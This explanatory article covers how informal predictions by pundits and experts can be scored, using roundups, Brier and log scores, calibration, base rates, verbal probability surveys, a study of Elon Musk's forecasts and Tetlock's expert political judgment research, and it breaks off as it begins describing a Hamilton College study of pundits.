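# How Accurate Are Informal Expert Predictions When They Are Scored Afterward?

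## What is a prediction roundup, and how is a prediction scored?

A prediction roundup is a list of predictions by one or more commentators, usually for the coming year, with no fixed questions and no scoring rule. Newspapers, trade magazines, consultancies and think tanks publish them around the turn of the year. Most contributors are pundits, people who comment on events for a public audience, whether as journalists, politicians, analysts or executives. A structured forecast is a number, such as a 30% chance, on a question whose deadline and resolution criteria were set in advance. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. Anyone can score a structured forecast once the deadline passes, but to score a roundup, a grader first has to supply any numbers, deadlines or criteria the writers left out.

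### What the lists contain

The Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2026* (2025) is a typical roundup. It has twenty questions, each answered yes or no by a named writer with a paragraph of reasons. Some of the predictions are close to checkable. Robin Harding notes that the renminbi stands at 7.01 to the dollar and that one-year forward contracts trade at 6.89, and expects the currency to end 2026 no higher than that. Others are harder to grade. Katie Martin predicts that the AI bubble will burst, but expects the giant companies to survive and any broad market fall to stop at 10 to 15 per cent. Many investors would not call that a burst bubble, and the list doesn't define one.

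The Irish Times' *Forecasting the world in 2026* (2025) has the same title and format. Its correspondents expect Ukraine to sign up to a peace plan, "though what form it will take is not clear". They also expect Chinese cars to outsell one of the German giants, but they don't name the market, and their argument relies on a Hungarian factory that starts up in October 2027, after the forecast year. The London correspondent, Mark Paul, answers "no" both to England winning the World Cup and to Keir Starmer surviving as prime minister. He is emphatic about the World Cup but admits his answer is partly a hope. He describes the Starmer answer as "a marginal call", yet a few lines later says he would be very surprised if Starmer got past the summer. A reader cannot tell whether Paul gave Starmer a 45% or a 10% chance of surviving.

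A prediction without resolution criteria can become hard to score within days. The same list includes a prediction that the US would not invade Venezuela, on the grounds that the forces off the coast were far too small. In early January 2026, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and brought him before an American court. Graders would disagree about whether that was an invasion or a raid.

Predictions in the trade press are often even looser. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism, collects predictions from people in the industry, and its 2026 edition was the sixteenth, according to the journalism organisation iMEdD. In an entry from Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2025), Terry Parris Jr. writes, "2026 will push us back toward the physical and tangible." It is hard to think of a 2026 event that would clearly refute this. A reader's commentary, *Nieman Lab's Predictions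 for Journalism 2026*, describes many of the entries as "warnings or wishcasting", though fairly kindly, since the collection shows what people in newsrooms are thinking.

The Economist has published its yearbook, The World Ahead, every November for more than 40 years. Its ten trends for 2027, which appear in German as NewsFlix's *Diese 10 Trends werden unsere Welt im Jahr 2027 kennzeichnen* (2026), include the era after Trump and the aftermath of the Iran war, both in general terms. Another trend, that 2027 will probably be the warmest year on record, can be checked against temperature records, but it includes no numerical probability.

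Some institutions take these lists seriously. FT Strategies' *The 2026 Nieman Lab predictions you can't miss* recommends the Nieman collection to senior media leaders who want to know what will shape their year. The Council of the European Union's *Prospects for 2026* (2026), compiled by the Council's research team, condenses 35 outlook reports from newspapers, think tanks, consultancies and research institutions. It generally includes a prediction when at least two independent sources support it. This rule tests whether the sources agree, without considering how accurate they have been in the past.

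Roundup writers often claim less for their predictions than these readers do. Breakingviews, the commentary arm of Reuters, introduced its list for 2026 by saying that the primary goal was to be interesting. The Daily Star in Bangladesh ran the list as *Gain and pain will battle for leading role in 2026*.

A few publishers go further and give probabilities. Bryan Walsh, introducing the 2026 list of the news site Vox, says that every prediction has one and promises a report card at the end of the year. These probabilities are sometimes lost when others repeat the predictions. The Council's digest, for example, says only that Beyoncé "might" release a rock album, which Vox had forecast. A probability is also of limited use without criteria for scoring the prediction. International Intrigue's *Our 2026 geopolitics predictions* puts 99% on "Europe can't shake the US" and 90% on "Cryptocurrency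 goes mainstream", but it is unclear what would count as a miss.

### Tournaments and markets

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions with deadlines and resolution criteria, and the participants enter probabilities, which they can usually revise until a question closes. The organisers then score each participant. They can also combine the entries into an aggregate forecast, for instance by taking the median. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament in the early 2010s. A typical question asked whether China would seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, before 1 January 2014. Superforecasters are people whom organisers selected because their forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

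Roundups and structured forecasts now sometimes appear in the same publication. The Economist's The World Ahead 2026 contains articles by its own journalists and by leaders from politics, business and science, as well as predictions by superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026*, these predictions included the chance of an in-orbit fuel transfer between two Starship vehicles. The public site Good Judgment Open also ran a linked challenge, which closed on 9 October 2026.

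In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law by 31 December and nothing otherwise, and that it trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks the bill has a 70% chance expects to make 8 cents by buying the contract. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% can buy the opposite contract, which that trader values at 45 cents, for about 38 cents. Purchases by the optimists push the price up and purchases by the sceptics push it down until the two balance. In general, a price of X cents implies a probability of X% (Levy's 2025 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*), so observers read 62 cents as a 62% chance.

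The rule is an approximation. It assumes that traders care only about expected profit, but real traders pay fees and dislike tying up money for a year. In a market with few trades, the last price may be days old. People who stake more money also move the price further, so it is not an average of everyone's opinion.

### Hit rate, Brier score and log score

The simplest measure of a list is its hit rate:

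hit rate = predictions that came true ÷ predictions scored

Few scoring methods work for predictions made in words. For worded outlooks, the verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, lists comparison by eye, yes/no scoring and sorting into categories. Its methods for probability forecasts can't be used on a prediction that doesn't give a probability.

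Meteorologists worked out how to use one long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that the checking of weather forecasts had already been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that Brier proposed is now the standard one for forecasts of all kinds. For N predictions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

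Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% pays 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% pays 0.25 every time, whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a convenient mark for no knowledge at all. (Some researchers, like Brier, add up the errors for both "yes" and "no". This doubles every figure, so that the no-knowledge mark becomes 0.5.)

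The log score uses the same inputs:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower log scores are also better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.69. The two scores differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they do later.

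If a pundit makes ten flat predictions and six come true, a grader who reads each as a claim of 100% scores the six hits 0 and the four misses 1, so the Brier score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. That is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Had the pundit said 60% for each of the same ten predictions, each hit would have scored 0.4² = 0.16 and each miss 0.6² = 0.36. The total would have been 0.96 + 1.44 = 2.40, for a Brier score of 0.24.

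Pundits who write "yes" rarely mean 100%, and Mark Paul plainly did not. But even if each "yes" is read as 80%, the same ten predictions score 0.28, which is worse than the coin-flipper's 0.25. A pundit who is right six times in ten beats the coin-flipper only with a stated confidence between 50% and 70%. If "yes" is read as 100%, the Brier score is the share of misses, so a flat list needs a hit rate above 75% to beat 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in a 1993 passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, wrote that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

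Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. To check it, a grader gathers all the predictions to which a forecaster gave roughly the same probability and computes

observed frequency = events that happened ÷ predictions in the group

When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions they make at 70% confidence come true, about 20% of those at 20%, and so on. Checking this takes many predictions. A pundit who is right 80% of the time in the long run will still get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight, so a single year's list is weak evidence about calibration. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

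### Difficulty and base rates

That one day in ten is a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind happen:

base rate = times the event happened ÷ times it could have happened

A base rate gives a starting estimate and also shows how hard a prediction was. In the Financial Times list, Leo Lewis notes that the odds of any Japanese prime minister lasting more than a year are poor, and predicts that Sanae Takaichi will last anyway. The Irish Times predicts that China will not invade Taiwan in 2026, a prediction that would have been correct in every year since 1949. A hit rate counts the two predictions equally, even though the base rate favors only the second.

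The distortion can be large. Suppose one pundit makes ten predictions of a kind that comes true 10% of the time, and four come true. Another makes ten predictions of a kind that comes true 95% of the time, and eight come true.

| | Long shots | Near-certainties |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 95% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% |
| Hits to expect from the base rate alone | 1 | 9.5 |
| Brier score of the flat predictions | 0.60 | 0.20 |
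| Brier score for stating the base rate each time | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The pundit with the 40% hit rate did much better than chance, since someone choosing blindly among such long shots would get four or more out of ten right only about once in 80 attempts. The pundit with the 80% hit rate did slightly worse than someone who knew only the base rate would have done.

The flat Brier scores in the table do not show this, because the long-shot pundit pays heavily for six misses at full confidence. Had that pundit said 40% each time, the score would have been 0.24, clearly better than the 0.33 available from the base rate. Yet 0.24 still looks worse than the other pundit's 0.20, which anybody could have beaten. Brier scores therefore compare people fairly only when they answered the same questions. Otherwise a grader has to measure each person against the base rate:

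skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score for stating the base rate)

By this measure the long-shot pundit, at 40% each time, has a skill of 0.27, and the pundit with the near-certainties has a skill of about −0.10.

### Why the scoring rule affects what people say

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

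q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.40 from reporting 100%. The log score is also proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

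Some plausible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a grader scored forecasts by their distance from the outcome instead of the square of that distance, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely would then expect a score of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

A hit rate is cruder still, because a correct "yes" earns the same credit whether the forecaster was 51% or 99% sure, so there is no reward for admitting doubt. Pundits also usually choose what to predict in a roundup, and the easiest way to get a high hit rate is to pick events that are almost certain to happen. Tournament entrants answer questions that somebody else wrote, and under the Brier score, a 95% "yes" gives them no advantage over anyone else who knew the event was nearly certain.

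## Which predictions are too vague to score?

A grader can score a prediction only if some outcome would make it wrong. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described famous pundits who offer vivid scenarios without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can check their accuracy. Recent lists of predictions about AI also omit most of these details.

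### Missing deadlines, soft verbs and undefined words

A prediction without a deadline can only be true or not true yet, as Greenberg and Travis M. point out in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* Elon Musk has said, "In the future, there will be no phones, just Neuralinks," meaning his company's brain implants. If people still carry phones in 2100, this prediction will not have failed. A grader who includes such predictions will record some hits from them but no misses. Adding the word "soon" hardly helps. In Lynch's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz writes that medicine will "soon" have its own "ChatGPT moment", which could mean 2026 or 2029.

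"Could" and "may" have a similar effect, because they fit almost any outcome. In the Stanford list, the bioengineer Russ Altman predicts that within a year "we may get clarity" on which of two ways of building scientific AI models is better. This prediction fits both clarity and continued confusion. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), Venky Ganesan, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, predicts that some of the aggressive spending on AI could bankrupt major companies. That prediction would not be wrong even if none went bankrupt.

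In November 2010 a group of economists and financiers warned Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve, that the Fed's planned asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation", in an open letter that Equitable Growth later reprinted. Inflation then stayed historically low. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, two signatories, Cliff Asness and Niall Ferguson, replied to critics that the letter had only warned of a risk, and that the risk still existed. That may be a fair reading of the letter, but it means no inflation figure, however low, could have counted against the warning.

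Other predictions have a date and a firm verb but depend on an undefined word. In the Stanford list, the computer scientist James Landay writes, "There will be no AGI (artificial general intelligence) this year." Two graders with different definitions of AGI could reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. Ordinary phrases can be ambiguous too. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, an extract from a guide to Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, puts the iPhone's share at 42% of American smartphones but only 6% of all mobile phones worldwide. Ballmer was badly wrong by the first measure but arguably right by the second.

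A prediction can also depend on a condition that the writer doesn't state. Musk once said that a Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed tube line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, would cost about $6 billion to build and about $20 to ride. Nobody has built one, so nobody can check these figures. Stating the condition helps a little. In a list that Pohl compiled at UC Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes, "If the bubble bursts, the economic damage will be severe." A grader knows to set this aside unless the AI bubble bursts, but Russell gives no date and doesn't say how much damage would count as severe.

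Predictions about trends often lack a threshold. In Nicoud's *The trends that will shape AI and tech in 2026*, a list from IBM, the researcher Peter Staar says "Robotics and physical AI are definitely going to pick up." Despite the "definitely", a few extra robots would be enough to make this prediction true. Landay expects "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's independence from foreign AI providers, to "gain huge steam", but admits that the term isn't well defined.

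Some writers qualify a whole list of predictions at once. In *18 Predictions for 2026*, Nielsen warns that many may not fully materialise by December but expects to be "directionally correct". He is candid about how hard one-year forecasts are, but a grader who accepts that standard has to give credit for any movement in the right direction.

### What "likely" means to different readers

Some predictions are clear enough about the event but give its probability in words. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack,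 which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

The attack never came, so the sentence was either an excellent forecast or a dreadful one, depending on whose number the grader used.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary by giving each of five expressions a number and a margin. "Almost certain" meant 93%, plus or minus about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, plus or minus 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and forbade writers to modify it with words like "serious". Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" objected that the numbers gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers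 were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article by David Wark, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, since only 49% of analysts were that close to the most common answer, and most answers fell between 25% and 95%. "Could", "might" and "possibly" also failed to meet it.

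Larger surveys show much the same pattern. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked out the spread of answers from Kucharski's data:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
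| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |

In official British usage, "realistic possibility" means a 40–50% chance, so the typical quiz-taker read it as something stronger. The quiz-takers were volunteers, many of them highly educated, so they may not represent the public. But a separate survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, summarised in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018), gave similar results. Nine in ten answers fell between 55% and 90% for "likely" and between 20% and 80% for "real possibility".

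A grader who reads "likely" as 75% will therefore be close to what most writers meant. "Could" is much harder to score, because readers' estimates of its meaning fall on both sides of 50%, and the grader can't tell whether the writer expected the event.

Even the meaning of "likely" varies by subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. One possible reason is that a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to a forecaster. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. Using language models to interpret these words doesn't remove the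 ambiguity, because their interpretations also vary, most of all for "possible", according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

Official definitions do little good if readers have to look them up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probability the writers meant. With the words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding a link to the definitions or a pop-up showing the numbers made no substantial difference. Printing the numbers in brackets right after the words raised the overlap to 66%. Kent's poets were right that many readers would miss the definitions, but that is a good reason to print the numbers.

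### How often Elon Musk's predictions came true on time

In 2025 Greenberg and Travis M. scored Musk's predictions for Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tools for better reasoning. They searched Musk's posts for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", and used Google to find news stories and interviews. They also asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI search tool, for as many predictions as possible, whether or not they had come true. They checked each result by hand.

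They kept a prediction only if it had a deadline and the deadline had passed. Otherwise, predictions that came true early would have counted at once, while the failures were still pending. Some deadlines were explicit, as in 2014, when Musk was confident that in less than a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls. They inferred others, as when Musk said in 2012 that China couldn't hide its property crisis "for much longer". They left out trivial predictions and those that Musk could easily make come true, such as Tesla making an announcement on a given Thursday.

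Greenberg and Travis M. list only seven predictions that they dropped for having no deadline or being impossible to verify. These include the Neuralink and Hyperloop predictions, as well as two that they count as having come true, that the internet would absorb other media and that warfare would move to autonomous drones. Of the 43 predictions that remained, 7 (about 16%) came true on time.

| Topic | Predictions | True on time |
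|---|---|---|
| Tesla or cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Society | 6 | 2 |
| Neuralink | 2 | 1 |
| Boring Company, COVID and Twitter/X (two each) | 6 | 0 |
| AI and other (one each) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 7 |

Hard predictions often fail, and a miss here includes things that happened late, so a low hit rate isn't damning by itself. But Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the 50% date, so that half his predictions will be late and half early. By that standard, 21 or 22 of the 43 should have come true on time. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of seven or fewer hits would be about 1 in 220,000. The real odds are less extreme because the predictions are not independent, since one delay at Tesla can make several predictions about self-driving cars fail. Bad luck is still a poor explanation for so few hits. Some people say that Musk's dates are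 really marketing, or targets to motivate staff, but Greenberg and Travis M. take his statement at face value.

The bigger doubt is that the search may favor failed predictions. It finds predictions that somebody quoted or that contain the search terms, and journalists may quote a famous person's failures more than the successes. When a product arrives on schedule, journalists write about the product, and few people go back to the forecast. The two researchers acknowledge this problem. They released a preliminary version and asked readers to point out omissions, but the corrections barely changed the result.

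The bias could explain the gap from Musk's 50% only if the search had missed 29 successes and no failures, which would make 36 hits out of 72. Counting all seven dropped predictions as successes would give only 14 out of 50, or 28%. The rule against predictions that Musk could easily make come true is harder to dismiss, because he may have been including them when he said half.

### Rewriting a vague line as a question

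In Lynch's list, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicts that "high-frequency 'AI economic dashboards'" will emerge in 2026 and track, by task and occupation, where AI is boosting productivity, displacing workers or creating new roles. This prediction is easier to score than most in the roundups because it gives a year and describes something that will or won't exist. A grader would still have to make many choices before scoring it, each with drawbacks.

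| Original wording | One possible rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "emergence" of "dashboards" | At least two new public websites, from different organisations | One excellent dashboard would count as a miss |
| "In 2026", "high-frequency" | Launch in 2026, with at least three monthly updates by 31 December | A site that opens in November can't qualify |
| "task and occupation level" | Figures for at least 50 occupations | Tasks drop out |
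| "boosting productivity, displacing workers, or creating new roles" | Employment or pay, grouped by the occupations' exposure to AI | Productivity drops out, and exposure to AI is not the same as its effect |
| (no publisher named) | Anyone except Brynjolfsson's own lab | The rule excludes one of the likeliest publishers |

The reason for excluding Brynjolfsson's lab is the same as for ignoring a Tesla announcement that Musk himself controls. Put together, the rules give this question:

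*By 31 December 2026, will at least two organisations other than Brynjolfsson's lab each have launched, during 2026, a free public website with at least three monthly updates on employment or pay in 50 or more occupations, grouped by exposure to AI?*

Scoring the question still requires someone to judge borderline cases, and it requires a probability that only Brynjolfsson can supply. The typical person in Kucharski's quiz took "will happen" to mean 100%, but Brynjolfsson may have meant much less.

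None of the thresholds is obviously right. Requiring one dashboard instead of two would make "yes" much easier to reach, so a grader who already knew the outcome could bias the result by choosing the threshold. Writing the criteria before the year begins is much safer.

The rewritten prediction also leaves out Brynjolfsson's main point, that arguments about AI's economic impact will "finally give way to careful measurement". It would be scored "yes" for two websites that nobody reads, even if economists went on arguing as before, and "no" for a single official series that changed the whole debate.

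### What precise questions leave out

Many forecasters think the meaning lost in precise questions is a good reason to avoid them. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports vigorous arguments for vague wording from professional forecasters. One example is a forecast by the private intelligence firm Stratfor that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would end with Tehran "eventually backing down". This implies that Iran would accept something worse than it wanted. A question about whether Iran will sign an agreement by 30 June is easy to settle but would miss this, because Iran could sign an agreement that gave it everything it asked for.

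Lehner and colleagues used people's judgment to score vague forecasts without rewording them. They took 237 predicted events from 14 documents, including Stratfor reports and two American National Intelligence Estimates. Several readers estimated the probability that each document implied for its events. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether each event had happened. On average, events happened at a rate within 11 percentage points of the probability that readers inferred. This is fairly good calibration, so a vague forecast can still contain information. The method is laborious, though, and it left 50 of the 237 events without a verdict. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time.

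Another response is to ask several narrow questions in place of the broad one. For Brynjolfsson's claim, a forecaster could also ask whether the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish a monthly series by exposure to AI, and whether a central bank will cite such figures in a policy report. A yearly survey could ask economists to estimate AI's effect on productivity, and the forecaster could ask whether their estimates will move closer together. Greenberg and Travis M. give similar advice to forecasters, who often find the parts of a hard question easier to estimate than the whole.

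A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose each of the four questions has an 80% chance of a "yes" if the broad claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% on the broad claim should move to 73% after a single "yes". If three questions come out "yes" and one "no", the odds in favour become

(0.8 ÷ 0.3)³ × (0.2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%. The 80% and 30% are themselves judgments, and critics of the broad claim may want different numbers. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent once the truth of the broad claim is given. If one company's payroll data feeds every dashboard and every central bank report, the four answers will tend to move together and say little more than one of them would alone.

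## How accurate are political pundits when researchers keep score?

Two research projects have scored large numbers of political predictions, and they handled the problem of vague predictions differently. In a study that ran for about two decades, Philip Tetlock wrote the questions himself and had experts answer in numbers. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Five students at Hamilton College in New York instead searched newspaper columns and television transcripts from the 2008 election season for predictions specific enough to check.

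### How Tetlock's study worked

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic ..." (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They came from politics, universities, business and journalism. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience in their fields. They made forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2003, on subjects both inside and outside their specialties.

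Experts rated the likelihood of each question's three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, Collins gives two examples. One is whether a government will lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. The other is whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. An expert who thinks the middle range most likely might answer 2, 6, 2, which a grader can read as 20%, 60% and 20%.

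This format probably explains why two very different totals circulate. Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* mentions some 28,000 predictions. If every answer consists of three ratings, 82,361 ratings make about 27,450 answers, or 97 per expert. That fits the sociologist Duncan Watts's figure of nearly a hundred predictions per expert, in a passage reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012). Although 82,361 does not divide evenly by three, the match is close enough that the larger total almost certainly counts ratings and the smaller one answers. Journal of Accountancy is therefore wrong to describe the 82,361 as questions.

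### What the experts beat and what beat them

Tetlock compared the experts with several alternatives:

| Alternative | How it forecasts | How the experts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (the "dart-throwing chimpanzee") | One third on each outcome | Slightly better overall |
| Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley | Judgment with little knowledge | Much better |
| Informed non-experts | Judgment from general knowledge | Barely better, if at all |
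| Simple extrapolation | More of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Equations fitted to past data | Much worse |

The comparison with chance has caused the most confusion. Tetlock scored the ratings on calibration and on discrimination, which measures how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The chimpanzee is perfectly calibrated when all its ratings are pooled, because it gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one-third and exactly one of them happens each time. But it has no discrimination, because it never rates one outcome above another.

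Louis Menand reported in *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review quoted on the blog Isegoria, that experts did worse on the first scale than if they had given every outcome a 33% chance. He concluded that they are poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys, but this relies on the first scale, where a human can at best tie the monkeys. Cato Unbound's summary of the overall result puts the average expert slightly ahead of random guessing.

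The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts are 90% confident of something, it happens about 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, that habit costs

(0.7 × 0.1²) + (0.3 × 0.9²) = 0.25,

which is the same as always saying 50%. A forecaster with the same knowledge who said 70% would have scored 0.21. So experts can know a good deal about which events are likely and still score like people who know nothing.

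The pundits were especially prone to predicting change. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* reports that optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. A rule that always predicts no change avoids this mistake, which is a large part of why it did so well.

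### Did experts really do no better than chance?

Many readers remember the book as proof that experts are useless. Tetlock has said that Michael Gove, a leader of the Brexit campaign, cited it as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* calls it a devastating critique of experts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the book did not show them to be no better than dart-tossing chimpanzees. It did show that experts working inside their own fields struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

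The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on the blog Bet On It, that even the book's figures understate experts' accuracy. Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", on which experts would have done far better than random guessing. Sorting the answers into three sensible ranges also made random guessing more accurate. If the question about GDP had allowed any number, a random guesser would have been as likely to predict growth of 400% as 2%.

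Caplan is right about chance as a benchmark, and his point explains why the experts' margin over random guessing is such a poor measure of what they know. It is a weaker defense of the experts in the other comparisons. Simple extrapolation would also have done well on easy questions, perhaps as well as the experts, so adding those questions might not have changed how the two ranked.

Caplan also stresses that the undergraduates, an elite group by most standards, did far worse than both the experts and the chimpanzee. The book therefore doesn't support the claim that a layperson's guess is as good as a specialist's. Knowing something about politics clearly helped, but knowledge beyond that added little. In a sentence Menand quotes, Tetlock saw no reason to think that contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than attentive readers of the New York Times.

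Tetlock and colleagues reported an exception in 2023. Tetlock had asked some experts in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, when the last forecasts came due, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude, so the result only suggests that the value of expertise depends on the topic. Both topics also change slowly. Tetlock said in 2015 that it is very hard for anyone to do much better than chance on most questions that look five years ahead, though forecasters did better in later tournaments with shorter deadlines.

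### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

Experience, doctorates, access to classified information and political ideology made little difference to accuracy. The better experts differed from the worse in how they thought. Tetlock described two styles of thinking, using the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs interpret events through one favourite theory and are confident in it. Foxes draw on many ideas, expect exceptions and are more willing to admit mistakes.

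Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, partly because they learned more from surprises. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a person should shift towards the rival view after an unexpected outcome, given the odds they stated beforehand. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Foxes were also less likely to misremember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they had been.

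Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%, presumably because foxes found it easy to see the case for every outcome. Foxes also did not beat the simple rules. The science journalist Sharon Begley wrote in a 2009 Newsweek column that mathematics often beats all but the best foxes.

Hedgehogs do produce a disproportionate share of the famous successes. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Tetlock gave the example of Winston Churchill, who saw very early that Britain could not coexist with Nazi Germany. Churchill was just as adamant against self-government for India, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler, but people forget that judgment. Tschoegl and Armstrong still see a use for hedgehogs, because an optimistic and a pessimistic one together show a client the range of things that could happen. That is a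 good reason to listen to several hedgehogs, though not to believe any particular one.

Tetlock also found that the most sought-after experts did worse. Begley calls fame the best predictor of accuracy "in a backward sort of way", and CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) calls it the one consistent differentiator. The book's own claim, as Menand quotes it, is narrower: experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". Overconfidence reduces accuracy, as the 90% example shows, but the finding does not mean that famous experts know less. It also does not show that fame makes people overconfident, since producers may prefer confident guests.

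### How the Hamilton students found predictions in print

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a 2011 study by Holly Donaldson, Russ Doubleday and three other Hamilton College seniors, examined what pundits said between September 2007 and December 2008. P. Gary Wyckoff, a public policy professor, supervised the work. The sample combined 22 of the most widely read American columnists (ten liberal, ten conservative and two independent) with 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday talk shows Meet the Press, This Week and Face the Nation. Two people were on both lists, so the sample had 56 pundits.

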